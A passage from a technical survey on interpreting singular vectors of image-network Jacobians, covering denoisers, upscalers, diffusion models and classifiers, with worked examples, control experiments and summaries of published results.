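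For a denoiser, the standard deviation of the noise can serve as a natural unit, because it is the same in every pixel. The ideal Jacobian is symmetric in these units. Rescaling one pixel in both the input and the output would generally break this symmetry.

An upscaler has no such built-in unit, but we can take one from the data. Let C be the covariance matrix of a collection of images. If we subtract the average image from each image x and write the result as C^(1/2)z, the coordinates z vary equally in every direction. This step is called whitening. We then decompose the matrix FC^(1/2). For a fixed F, the leading output pattern of this matrix is the direction in which the outputs vary most across the collection.

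If uniform brightness has a standard deviation of 5 and alternation has 1, the sharpening example becomes diag(5, 2), and brightness has the larger singular value. After the change of units, the operator is diag(10, 2) and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, which again gives diag(5, 2). Whitening therefore removes the dependence on input units, but the result still depends on the output units.

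Whitening would probably move coarse patterns up the ranking for EDSR, because photographs vary most at coarse scales. The leading input patterns might no longer be rapid oscillations. However, the result would depend on the collection of images used, and most of those images would not set the switches to the positions frozen in F.

### Gain and contribution

For the operator diag(3, 1) and the input (0.1, 5), the first singular pair has three times the gain of the second but contributes 0.3 to the output, while the second contributes 5. The second pair accounts for 99.6% of the output's squared length.

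In general, pair i contributes the image σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ, which has length σᵢ|vᵢᵀx|. Because the output patterns are orthogonal, the squared lengths of all the contributions add up to ‖Fx‖². The share of pair i is therefore

σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)² / ‖Fx‖².

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues write in the captions to their CycleGAN figures that output patterns with large singular values reveal the areas with the largest contributions. A large singular value shows only that the output would be large if the photograph contained much of the corresponding input pattern. Locating the largest contributions also requires the products vᵢᵀx, which could be small for a rapidly oscillating vᵢ if the photograph is smooth in that area.

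The products are easy to compute once we have the patterns, but the pairs with the largest contributions may not be among those we have computed. We can check this with the formula. Fx is the network's output minus the residual r, so we can find its squared length without computing any pairs. If the ten computed pairs supply 20% of that squared length, the other 80% comes from pairs we have not computed.

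If the operator is fixed, we can rank the singular vector pairs by the average of σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)² over many images. In a network with ReLUs, where the operator varies with the image, the third pair for one image may be unrelated to the third pair for another, so averaging pair by pair can mislead. It is more meaningful to compute the share of the output that the ten strongest pairs supply for each image, then average that share over images. The residual should be reported separately because it belongs to no pair and may reinforce or cancel some of the pairs' contributions.

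How much each singular vector pair contributes to the output depends on which pixel value is treated as zero. For the two-pixel upscaler and the image (5, 3), the brightness pair supplies 98% of the squared output and the contrast pair 2%. If we subtract the average brightness of 4, the input becomes (1, −1) and the contrast pair supplies all of the output. The first calculation describes the whole output, and the second describes how it differs from the output for a uniform image of brightness 4. The second is usually better for questions about texture or edges.

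### What printing changes

A pattern spread evenly over all 196,608 values of a colour image has entries about one sixtieth the size of those in a pattern spread over 50 values. To make both visible, software usually rescales each pattern to the full range from black to white, so a pattern that contributes 0.3 to the output looks as strong as one that contributes 5.

Rescaling each picture so that its smallest value is black and its largest is white also moves zero. The upscaler's first output pattern, which is proportional to (1, 2, 1), becomes (0, 1, 0), so a broad hump looks like a single lit pixel. The pattern (1, 0, −1) becomes (1, 0.5, 0), with zero at mid-grey. Black then stands for a positive number in the first picture and a negative number in the second. Using mid-grey for zero in every picture, with the same range on both sides, avoids this. Printing the contributions σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ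 on one common scale also shows which are large.

Taking absolute values, another common choice, can destroy the pattern. It turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), so the finest possible oscillation becomes uniform brightness. Shrinking a picture for print can also average this oscillation to flat grey.

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues show some pairs as enlarged crops in their main text and others uncropped in their appendix. A crop should come with the fraction of the pattern's squared length that lies inside it, because a weak background can account for much of the rest. Suppose 50 values of a pattern are 0.1 and account for half of its squared length. If the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 196,558 values, each has a magnitude of only 0.0016. On a display that runs from −0.1 to 0.1 in 256 grey levels, this background differs from zero by just two levels, so half of the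 pattern's squared length is practically invisible even without a crop.

A page showing only the strongest patterns can also misrepresent the whole operator. If ten pairs have gain 2 and the other 196,598 have gain 1, the ten account for only 0.02% of the sum of squared gains. We can estimate this sum without finding all the pairs. If the entries of an image z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of ‖Fz‖² equals the sum of all squared gains. Averaging ‖Fz‖² over a few dozen such images usually gives a good estimate.

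Choosing the most recognisable of the computed patterns for publication adds a bias that no calculation on the published patterns can remove. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the selection rule in advance, for example by printing the ten computed pairs with the highest gains and the ten with the largest contributions.

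## Architecture, data or learning: where the patterns come from

A wave-like singular vector can come from the network's architecture, from simple statistics of its training images, or from something more specific that it learned. If the architecture alone can produce a pattern, an untrained network should show it too. If simple statistics are enough, a linear filter fitted to the same images should show it. A localised pattern can also come from the input image, because the layout of active and inactive ReLUs follows the image's outlines.

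### Waves from the data alone

The best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter. For images with mean zero and covariance matrix C, and independent noise of variance s² in every pixel, the general formula in *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime* (2026) becomes

W = C(C + s²I)⁻¹.

The singular vectors of the best linear denoiser are the eigenvectors of the image covariance C, which are the principal components of the images. A component with variance λ has gain λ/(λ + s²), as in the two-pixel Gaussian example. This holds even if the images aren't Gaussian, but then a non-linear denoiser can usually do better.

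Suppose the covariance of two pixels depends only on the offset between them, not on where they are in the image. Every row of C is then a shifted copy of the same list of covariances. If the borders wrap around, multiplying by C is a convolution, so the singular vectors of C are Fourier waves, like those of any single convolutional layer. W has the same singular vectors. A dense matrix fitted to enough such images would have them too, even though it isn't built as a convolution.

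For example, each pixel in a ring of eight might be the sum of two neighbouring random numbers divided by √2, where the random numbers are independent and have variance 1. Each pixel then has variance 1, covariance ½ with each of its two neighbours, and zero covariance with the others. A wave that advances by the angle θ per pixel has variance 1 + cos θ. With noise variance s² = 1, the Wiener filter's gains for frequencies 0 to 4 are 0.667, 0.631, 0.5, 0.227 and 0, so the slowest waves come first when ordered by singular value.

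As with a small convolution kernel, the rows of this filter (its receptive filters) are local, although its singular vectors cover the whole image. Each row has a weight of 0.42 on its own pixel, 0.15 on each neighbour, and at most 0.04 in magnitude elsewhere.

Photographs of varied scenes have nearly the same statistics at every position in the image, but centred portraits do not, because the eyes are always in roughly the same place. The Wiener filter for portraits therefore has different patterns from the one for varied scenes. Each filter is a fixed matrix, so neither can explain patterns that follow the contours of a particular photograph.

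### Contours, disks and shuffled faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a face denoiser whose patterns oscillated along the contours of the face. To find out whether the patterns came from the faces or from the network, they trained denoisers on artificial images for which they knew, at least approximately, what an ideal denoiser would do.

They first used images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, where α sets the degree of smoothness. Bandlets, which are harmonic patterns that follow the contours, are known to be near-optimal for such images. When the patterns are sorted by strength, the kth squared coefficient falls as k^(−(α+1)). The number of coefficients that stand out from the noise then grows as s^(−2/(α+1)) as the noise level s falls. Each contributes an error of about s², so the total error falls as s^(2α/(α+1)). For α = 4, every 10 dB improvement in the noisy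 image should improve the denoised one by 8 dB.

The trained networks closely matched these rates for several values of α, and their leading eigenvectors were harmonics within the regions and along the boundary. The networks can therefore learn such patterns when they suit the images. The experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data, because both explanations predict the same result. "Near-optimal" describes how fast the error falls, so the error itself could still exceed the minimum by a constant factor.

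Disk images provide a sharper test because they vary in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. If the noise is weak, the clean images that fit a noisy disk differ only by small changes in these five properties. The ideal Jacobian then has five non-negligible gains, and the expected squared error is 5s².

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a UNet on 100,000 disk images of 80 by 80 pixels. At s = 0.04, its first five eigenvectors closely matched the five expected directions. The next five were harmonics along the edge of the disk and in the background. Their gains were not negligible, so the network let through noise that an ideal denoiser would remove. The number of non-zero gains rose as the noise fell, whereas for an ideal denoiser it should approach five.

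The superfluous harmonics could still come partly from the data. The disks appear in many positions, so their covariance matrix has many non-zero eigenvalues. A Wiener filter fitted to them would pass many wave-like patterns, and more of them at lower noise levels. A network that partly behaved like this filter would also have more patterns than it needs. But the filter cannot adapt to the edge of a particular disk, so it is not the whole explanation.

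Two smaller experiments largely rule out this route. In one, all the training images were copies of a single face at different brightnesses, so both the ideal denoiser and the best linear one have a single pattern, the face. The trained network's first eigenvector was nearly identical to the face, but two-dimensional harmonics with non-zero gains followed it. In the other, the images were sine waves of one frequency with varying phase and intensity. These need only two patterns, but the network again used additional harmonics. The extra patterns must come from the architecture or the training procedure. We can't tell which from these experiments, because all the networks were convolutional and trained in much the same way.

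For the third kind of test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to all 100,000 faces. This loses no information, because an ideal denoiser could put the pixels back, remove the noise and shuffle them again. The Wiener filter would also do exactly as well as before, with the same gains and shuffled patterns. The UNet's error, however, was much higher and fell more slowly as the noise decreased. Since only the pixels' positions had changed, the extra error must come from a mismatch between the network and the new arrangement.

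The network could have used distant pixels, because its receptive field of 92 by 92 pixels is larger than the image. But the correlations were apparently much harder to learn once related pixels were far apart. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues put the eigenvectors' pixels back in their original places, they still saw harmonics adapted to the face, though noisier and less well aligned with its features. So the network had learned face-like patterns from scrambled images. The experiment is good evidence that architecture affects how well a denoiser learns, but the eigenvectors also reflect the data.

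Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that the convolutions produce the oscillations and that the ReLUs must be what adapts them to the image. They do not prove this or give a formal definition of the patterns.

### Waves without training data

A convolutional network can remove noise from an image without having seen any other image. One starts with random weights, adjusts them to make the output resemble the noisy image, and stops early. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, explain this with the singular vectors of the Jacobian that contains the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every weight. The Jacobian discussed so far contains derivatives with respect to the input pixels instead.

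Its output singular vectors are still images, but its input singular vectors are lists of weight changes. A large singular value means that a small change to the weights can produce much of the output pattern. During training, the part of the error along output pattern i shrinks by the factor

(1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ

after t steps, where η is the step size. The network therefore fits the patterns with large singular values first.

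For a two-layer network with a fixed convolution, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi prove that the output patterns are approximately sine and cosine waves whatever the kernel, which determines only the singular values. In the proof, they multiply the Jacobian by its transpose. With many randomly initialised channels, each entry of the product depends only on the offset between two output pixels, so the product is a convolution. A Wiener filter has waves for the same mathematical reason, but its symmetry comes from the images rather than the network.

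For the blur (1, 2, 1)/4 on a ring of eight pixels, in the limit of very many channels, the formula gives σ² = 0.405 for uniform brightness and 0.039 for alternating light and dark pixels. After ten training steps with η = 1, 0.6% of the initial error in brightness remains, compared with 67% for the alternating pattern. Because photographs consist mostly of slow waves and noise contains all waves equally, stopping early keeps most of the photograph and leaves out much of the noise.

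The theorem requires a very wide network, with at least a constant times n/ε⁸ channels, where n is the number of output pixels and ε is the tolerated error. For ε = 0.1, the minimum is 100 million times n, multiplied by that constant. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi also examined a four-layer network with 64 channels and 512 outputs. Its first five output patterns were close to low-frequency waves and changed little during training. The 20th, 50th, 100th and 150th contained higher frequencies but were far from pure waves.

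The effect also depended on fixed convolutions, such as the interpolation in many upsampling layers. When the network could learn its convolution kernels, it fitted a natural image only slightly faster than noise, and the difference vanished as the network grew.

This evidence suggests how harmonics could enter a denoiser even when its training images don't require them, since gradient descent produces some output patterns more easily than others. Nobody has proved that this explains the disk results, which came from deeper networks trained on many images. The evidence also doesn't show that the input-output Jacobian of an untrained network has waves as singular vectors.

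### Evidence that the data set the pattern

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue against explaining the behaviour of denoisers by their convolutions in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They examined rows of the Jacobian, which they call sensitivity fields, in diffusion models. Earlier work had attributed the small area these rows cover to the design of convolutional networks.

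They compared a UNet with a diffusion transformer (DiT), whose attention mechanism lets every part of the image influence every other part. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10. The rows for the central pixel, averaged over 32 samples, had similar shapes in the two networks and resembled the rows of a Wiener filter. In a UNet trained on centred faces, a row's shape depended on the pixel's position, and a pixel near one eye was sensitive to the area around the other eye.

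Their most direct evidence comes from changing the data but not the architecture. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new UNet. The letter then appeared in the network's rows at the lower noise levels, even though the letter's parts are not next to each other.

The Wiener filter explains why a faint letter can have such an effect. Suppose the W covers 100 pixels that share one colour value, drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. The standard deviation is only 0.058 in each pixel, but 0.58 along the whole pattern, because the pixels change together. The filter can therefore separate the whole letter from noise much better than it can separate a single pixel, and it uses the whole letter to estimate each pixel.

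This shows that training data can produce non-local filters in a convolutional network, so convolutions do not force the rows to be local. Architecture may still have a large influence, since the UNet performed badly on shuffled faces. Shuffling moves almost all the correlations to distant pixels, whereas the W only adds one simple pattern per colour channel to otherwise unchanged images.

Lukoianov and colleagues also measured how well simpler models predict the images that a trained UNet generates from the same initial noise. The table gives r², where 1 means perfect agreement. Their own model averages training images and uses the Wiener filter to decide which pixels to compare. The last row compares the UNet with a copy trained from another random starting point.

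| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Model by Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same architecture, new training run | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On faces, the linear filter predicts most of what the UNet does. On the other two data sets, two training runs of the UNet agree with each other far better than either simple model agrees with the UNet, so much of the network's behaviour there is reproducible but does not follow from the covariance of the images. It could come from more complex statistics, from the architecture or from both.

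The analysis assumes that the rows are the same for all input images, which Lukoianov and colleagues call a strong assumption. It rules out patterns that follow the contours of a particular image, which are the ones that interested Kadkhodaie and colleagues. The claim that data statistics cause locality is therefore well supported for average rows, but it doesn't explain singular vectors that adapt to individual images.

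### Transformers without harmonic patterns

In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that equally good denoisers with different architectures can have different singular vectors, so the data alone does not determine them. They computed Jacobian eigenvectors for a UNet and a DiT that required the same amount of computation and worked directly on pixels. With 100,000 training images, the UNet had harmonic patterns like those in the face denoiser. The DiT had what they call "random sparse patterns", which looked much the same whether it was trained on 10 images or 100,000.

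With 100,000 training images, the two networks denoised almost equally well. With 1,000 or 10,000, the DiT had a much smaller gap between its performance on training images and on new ones. A denoiser can therefore generalise without harmonic eigenvectors.

However, two denoisers can have similar errors but very different Jacobians, so an ideal denoiser may not have the sparse patterns. A DiT's Jacobian may also be far from symmetric, in which case its eigenvectors are not its singular vectors. If many gains are nearly equal, small irregularities can turn smooth patterns into isolated spots.

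The abstract of the later conference version, *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers*, replaces the claim that DiTs lack harmonic patterns with the claim that non-linear operations prevent this kind of analysis for transformers. The new claim seems too strong, because a transformer still has a Jacobian with singular vectors. It only lacks the exact formula f(y) = Jy of bias-free ReLU networks, so the patterns do not add up to the denoised image.

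Lukoianov and colleagues found similar rows in a UNet and a DiT, but they averaged over samples, so the two networks could still have different eigenvectors at individual images. Suppose a denoiser's gains on two pixels are 0.9 and 0.5 at one image, and 0.5 and 0.9 at another. At each image, the singular vectors are single pixels. The average matrix multiplies both pixels by 0.7, so its singular vectors could equally be waves.

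An and colleagues then looked at the DiT's attention maps, which record how strongly each position draws on every other. The maps concentrated on nearby positions as the number of training images grew, which fits the view that a network can learn locality from data. They also restricted the first six of twelve layers to nearby positions. For the smaller DiT trained on 10,000 face images, this improved a standard score of the generated images, where lower is better, from 9.69 to 8.46. With 100,000 face images, the restriction made little difference to the same model, and in some other tests it made the score slightly worse. Built-in locality may therefore matter most when there are too few images to learn it from.

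Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, also found a tendency towards local denoising in several architectures. This suggests that convolution is not the only cause, but it doesn't show that the data is responsible, because the networks also share a training objective that could explain the tendency.

The two sides disagree about how much convolution contributes to locality. They have little direct conflict over harmonic singular vectors, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues decomposed the Jacobians of convolutional networks at single images, while Lukoianov and colleagues averaged rows in a UNet and a DiT. Training a DiT on the disks would connect the two questions. If the DiT also used superfluous harmonics, convolution could not be their only source.

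### Controls for a claim about learning

A claim that a network learned a particular pattern needs comparisons that remove one possible source at a time.

| Comparison | If the pattern is still there |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and input image, random weights | The architecture or the input image can produce it without training |
| Same architecture and data, another random start | It is not an accident of one training run |
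| Training images with one fixed pixel shuffle, patterns unshuffled afterwards | The data can produce it even when the architecture is a poor match |
| Wiener filter fitted to the training images | The covariance of the images can produce it |

The best-known precedent for using random weights is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. Maps of the plain gradient changed when the upper layers became random, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly did. We cannot use a map that stays the same to find out what the replaced weights had learned. In a second test, they trained classifiers on randomly assigned labels.

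Later work questioned how much these tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can influence the outcome. If each image contains only one object, for example, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that the lower layers still have their trained weights early in the test, so channels with strong activations tend to remain influential, which limits how much any map can change. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score well on the test.

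Both objections apply to singular vectors. If only the upper layers of a network are randomised, the lower ReLUs keep their switch positions, which preserve the outlines of the photograph. Randomising every layer avoids this, but even an untrained ReLU can record an outline, as the earlier twelve-pixel example showed. A pattern that changes when the weights are randomised depends on the weights, but it doesn't necessarily represent an eye or a contour. The test applies only to the interpretation of the pictures, because the decomposition describes the matrix correctly for any weights.

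The overlap between trained and untrained networks also needs to be measured. Ten random directions in a space of 6,400 pixels capture on average only 0.16% of the energy of any given pattern. Smooth patterns overlap much more than that even when they have no common origin, so a high overlap means little unless it exceeds the overlap with other sets of smooth patterns. It is better to compare against several untrained networks, because a single random initialization may be unusual.

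Retraining from another random start shows whether a pattern is reproducible, but it cannot identify the source because both runs have the same architecture and data. Shuffling the pixels of the training images changes the data. If every image gets the same shuffle, the correlations between pixels remain but move to new positions. If each image gets its own random shuffle, every pair of pixels has the same covariance, and a Wiener filter can distinguish only uniform brightness from everything else. Waves of nonzero frequency in a network trained on such images would therefore suggest that the architecture or the training procedure produced them.

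The linear baseline needs a good estimate of the covariance, as *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime* notes. With 1,000 images of 6,400 pixels, the estimated covariance has at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so the filter discards at least 5,400 directions whether or not real images vary along them. Averaging the covariances over all positions reduces this problem, but it assumes that the statistics are the same everywhere, which guarantees wave patterns in the baseline.

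Parts of a network may also differ in how close they are to the baseline. *Beyond the Estimate* (2026) examines image generators that have one pathway for the picture's general content and another that works directly on the noisy pixels. In tests with small changes to the input, the pixel pathway was closer to the Wiener filter.

For an upscaler such as EDSR, the corresponding baseline is the best linear upscaler. If y is the small image and x the large one, its matrix is

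E[xyᵀ] (E[yyᵀ])⁻¹,

where E is the average over training pairs with mean zero. If its leading input patterns were also rapid oscillations, EDSR's oscillations would need no explanation beyond the covariance of the images. The baseline could not explain why EDSR's patterns sit on an eye or a nose, because its matrix is the same for every photograph. An untrained EDSR with the same photograph as input would show whether the outlines recorded by its ReLUs are enough.

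## Testing a reading by changing the input or the network

From a singular vector pair we can predict what the real network will do. If we add a small amount ε of the input pattern v to the photograph x₀, the output should change by εσu:

f(x₀ + εv) ≈ f(x₀) + εσu.

For a ReLU network this is exact until the first ReLU switches, because up to that point the frozen network and the real one agree. To test it, we run the network on x₀ and on x₀ + εv and compare the difference with εσu. The relative error is

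‖f(x₀ + εv) − f(x₀) − εσu‖ / (|ε|σ),

which is 0 if the prediction is exact and 1 if the output doesn't change at all.

### How far the prediction holds

The small ReLU network with two input pixels has the leading pattern v = (0.97, 0.23) at the input (2, 1), with a gain of 2.29. Adding εv to this input switches no units for any positive ε, so the prediction is exact. For negative ε, the first unit switches at ε = −1.35, and the relative error is 5% at ε = −1.5 and 28% at ε = −2. The test should therefore use both signs of ε.

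In a large network, the first unit switches at a very small ε. A unit whose input z changes at rate z′ along v switches near ε = −z/z′. If a million units had switching points spread evenly between 0 and 100, the first would switch at about ε = 0.0001. One switch among a million usually matters little, so it is better to plot the relative error against ε and report where it passes a chosen limit, such as 10%.

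At very small steps, the test checks only the computation, because any correctly computed pair of the Jacobian passes. An error that stays large as ε shrinks, before rounding error dominates, suggests that the pair was computed from the wrong matrix. With instance normalisation, for example, the frozen layer transmits a uniform change in brightness that the real layer cancels, so the relative error for that pattern is 1 at every step size. CycleGAN uses instance normalisation, so its test needs pairs of the Jacobian rather than pairs of the frozen operator.

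To learn about a printed pattern v, we need to change the input in steps large enough to see. If v is spread evenly over 196,608 values, changing each by one grey level out of 255 requires ε = 1.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If v is spread evenly over 50 values, the same change requires only ε = 0.028. A reported ε should therefore come with the largest pixel change it causes.

Even at visible steps, a correct prediction shows that v leads to u but does not show that either vector has a meaning. If the reading "this oscillation makes the network draw an eye" is right, adding the same v to a photograph of a blank wall should also produce something like an eye. It should not if the eye in u comes only from the photograph that set the switches. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues report no such test for EDSR.

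### Directions for comparison

By definition, the leading pattern changes the frozen network's output more than a random direction of the same length. In many dimensions, a random direction's gain is close to the root mean square of all the gains. For the sharpening kernel (−1, 6, −1)/4, the root mean square is 1.54, compared with 2 for the leading pattern and about 1 for smooth patterns. For the blur (1, 2, 1)/4, it is 0.61, compared with 1 for the leading pattern and almost 1 for any smooth pattern.

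If we compared only against random directions, the blur's gain for uniform brightness would look unusually high. We also need image-like directions of the same length, such as the difference between two photographs or the leading pattern from another photograph. If the other photograph's pattern changes the output just as much, the high gain is not specific to the photograph under study. The relative error for each direction d should use the predicted change εJd, where J is the Jacobian, because some directions may set off more switches than others.

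### Large steps in denoisers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the linear prediction in four diffusion models in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*. Time t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. At t = 0.7, the prediction stayed close to the real output even for steps of length 40, which change each value by 0.36 when spread evenly over a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. At t = 0, the error was much larger.

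A linear prediction of an ideal denoiser's output can be more accurate when there is more noise. For the pixel that is either 2 or −2, the ideal denoiser at noise variance s² is f*(y) = 2 tanh(2y/s²). For a step of 0.5 from y = 0, the linear prediction is 2 when s² = 1, but the true output is 1.52. When s² = 4, the prediction is 0.5 and the true output is 0.49.

However, Chen and colleagues compared the lengths and directions of whole outputs, which include f(x₀). Suppose f(x₀) has length 100, the predicted and real changes each have length 10, and all three are perpendicular to each other. The predicted and real outputs then have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the predicted change is in the wrong direction. The relative error defined above would be 1.41.

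Chen and colleagues also used singular vectors to edit pictures. The user marks a region, such as the eyes, and the method finds a direction that changes the denoised image there. It then removes the parts of that direction that most affect the rest of the image and adds the result to the noisy image. The generator then completes the image. Steps between −15 and 15 changed features such as eye size or the curl of hair. Human evaluators judged 80% of the edits successful, compared with 55% for the best of five other methods. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) also reports that steps along singular vectors changed gender, hairstyle and colour.

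These edits are better evidence of what a direction means than a printed pattern is, because people could recognise the effect in the real network's output. When Chen and colleagues applied directions found in one image to others, 91% of the edits succeeded, and images without the relevant feature hardly changed. But the user's mask had already selected the eyes, and after the removal step the direction was usually no longer a singular vector. The remaining generation steps may also have turned a vague change into a plausible face.

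### Directions that change a classifier's answer

A direction can strongly affect a classifier's output without showing anything a person would call a feature. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that strongly changes a hidden layer's output for many photographs. They computed it from the layer's Jacobians at 64 photographs. Because they limited the largest pixel change instead of the Euclidean length, the results are generalised singular vectors.

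Each pattern was added to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with no pixel changed by more than 10 of 255 grey levels, to count how often the predicted class changed. For the most effective layer reported in each network, the predicted class changed for 52% of the photographs in VGG-16, 60% in VGG-19 and 44% in ResNet50.

A higher gain did not always mean more changed predictions. In four layers of VGG-19, the gains were 785, 1,275, 1,601 and 3,064, and the corresponding patterns changed 60%, 33%, 50% and 52% of the predictions. Each gain measures amplification only up to the hidden layer, and the later layers determine how much of the disturbance reaches the class scores.

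Many of the patterns look like edges. To the eye, they resemble images that excite an early layer of another classifier, so Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they disrupt edge detection. In their tests on other networks, the pattern computed from VGG-19 changed 60% of VGG-16's predictions and 47% of ResNet50's, more than the patterns computed from those two networks did. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) reports that newer classifiers are also vulnerable to patterns of this kind, and that the patterns still transfer between models.

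Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether trained classifiers with ReLUs are sensitive to Fourier waves, which are the singular vectors of a chain of convolutions without ReLUs if the borders wrap around. A single wave, limited to 10 grey levels and added to every photograph, changed 35% to 50% of the predictions of four ImageNet classifiers. The same wave was used for all four. Random noise with the same limit changed 8% to 12%. The wave may have had a somewhat greater Euclidean length than the noise, but this cannot explain the gap, since doubling the noise still changed only 15% to 20% of the predictions.

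Changing single pixels had almost no effect. A network without convolutions, trained on the same smaller images, mostly lacked the sensitive frequencies, which suggests that convolution contributes to this sensitivity. But convolution alone isn't sufficient, because three of four convolutional networks for handwritten digits changed fewer than 1% of their predictions.

Symmetry may help explain why waves affect so many photographs. If we shift an image, the Jacobian of a convolutional layer shifts with it, apart from the effects of borders and stride. Averaging JᵀJ over all shifts of an image therefore gives a convolution, whose singular vectors are waves. So a pattern chosen to affect many photographs may look like stripes even if the Jacobian at each photograph has localised patterns. Tsuzuku and Sato judged that their stripes would not change what a person recognises.

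### Whether people notice the same changes

If a network is a good model of human vision, people should notice changes along its high-gain directions more easily than changes along its low-gain directions. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues tested this with six layers of VGG-16 in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017). They computed the highest-gain and lowest-gain patterns for each of six photographs, then tested ten people to find how strong each pattern had to be for them to detect it. If visibility is proportional to gain, a pattern with 100 times the gain should be detectable at a hundredth of the strength.

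The early layers matched human sensitivity better than the deeper ones. The high-gain patterns of deeper layers were easier to see, but the low-gain patterns generally were too, and people should hardly have noticed those.

In a second experiment, Berardino and colleagues compared models trained to predict people's ratings of distorted images. On new ratings, a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, and a 12-parameter model of the brain's visual relay centre reached 0.82. But the small model's highest- and lowest-gain patterns matched human sensitivity much better than the network's did. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues compared their networks with human vision by how the patterns looked. An experiment like this one would test that comparison directly.

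In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several models at once by searching for two patterns whose ratio of gains varies most between models. Across four models of early vision, the ratio varied widely for the chosen patterns but not for two random ones. In thousands of dimensions, two random patterns usually have nearly the same gain in any one model, so their ratio is close to 1. Similar responses to random patterns are therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same sensitive directions.

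### Raising and lowering the gains by training

Graikos and colleagues changed the gains themselves, after comparing three latent-space transformers: SiT-S, SiT-XL, and SiT-XL trained with an additional objective called REPA. In that comparison, the leading gains ranked the models in the same order as image quality did, while denoising error gave no clear order. The gains differed most clearly in the early and middle stages of generation. Because the three models also differ in size or training, the comparison cannot show that the gains cause the differences in image quality.

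They therefore trained new models with a second term in the loss:

‖f(x_t) − x₀‖² + τ‖f(x_t + δv) − x₀‖².

Here x₀ is the clean image, x_t is its noisy version, and τ sets the weight of the second term. Writing e = f(x_t) − x₀ for the denoising error, the second term is approximately τ‖e + δJv‖². The choice of v determines its effect:

- If v is random with mean zero, the average effect is to penalise ‖Jv‖², which lowers the gains.
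- If v = −e, the term is smallest when Je = e/δ, so training pushes the gain along the error towards 1/δ. An ideal denoiser's error lies mostly along its leading patterns, so this should raise the leading gains most.

For the second choice, they set the target 1/δ to k times a running estimate of the gain along e, and kept only the largest 5% of the values in e. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. All the models were trained on ImageNet, and each score uses 50,000 generated images.

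| Model | Added training term | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | None | 59.78 |
| SiT-S | Error direction, k = 3 | 58.88 |
| SiT-S | Error direction, k = 5 | 54.43 |
| SiT-S | Error direction, k = 10 | 56.75 |
| SiT-S | Random directions, τ = 0.1 | 56.07 |
| SiT-S | Random directions, τ = 1 | 63.19 |
| SiT-S | Error (k = 5) and random (τ = 0.1) | 52.43 |
| SiT-B, a larger transformer | None | 41.12 |
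| SiT-B | Error direction, k = 3 | 36.82 |
| UNet | None | 60.76 |
| UNet | Error direction, k = 5 | 55.10 |

Training along the error direction raised the leading gains and improved the images, including in the convolutional UNet. The strong random penalty made the images worse, and it lowered the leading gains when the generator used guidance (a technique that strengthens the influence of the class label). These results support a causal link. But the weak random penalty improved the FID by 3.7 points while leaving the ten leading gains unchanged. Graikos and colleagues suggest that it suppressed weak, irrelevant directions, but they do not report that model's gains in those directions.

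The training term may also help because the perturbed input x_t − δe contains a trace of the clean image, which makes the task easier, as they acknowledge. When they instead tried to increase the output's response along e directly, the FID rose to about 65. They also warn that gains alone cannot determine quality, since a model that had memorised one image per class could have a huge gain and still generate a poor set of images.

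A test on two-dimensional data with several clusters suggests how larger gains can help. After training along the error direction, the gains were larger and fewer generated points fell between clusters. An ideal denoiser needs a high gain where two clean images are equally plausible, as with the pixel that is either 2 or −2. If the gain there is too low, the generator is more likely to produce a blend of the two.

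None of this shows what an individual vector means, because the training changes many gains and patterns at once. To test whether one pattern represents an ear, we could remove it from the noisy input, replacing x with x − (vᵀx)v, and let the generator finish. We would then repeat this with image-like patterns of the same strength. Over many pictures, we would count how often the ear changes and how often something else does.
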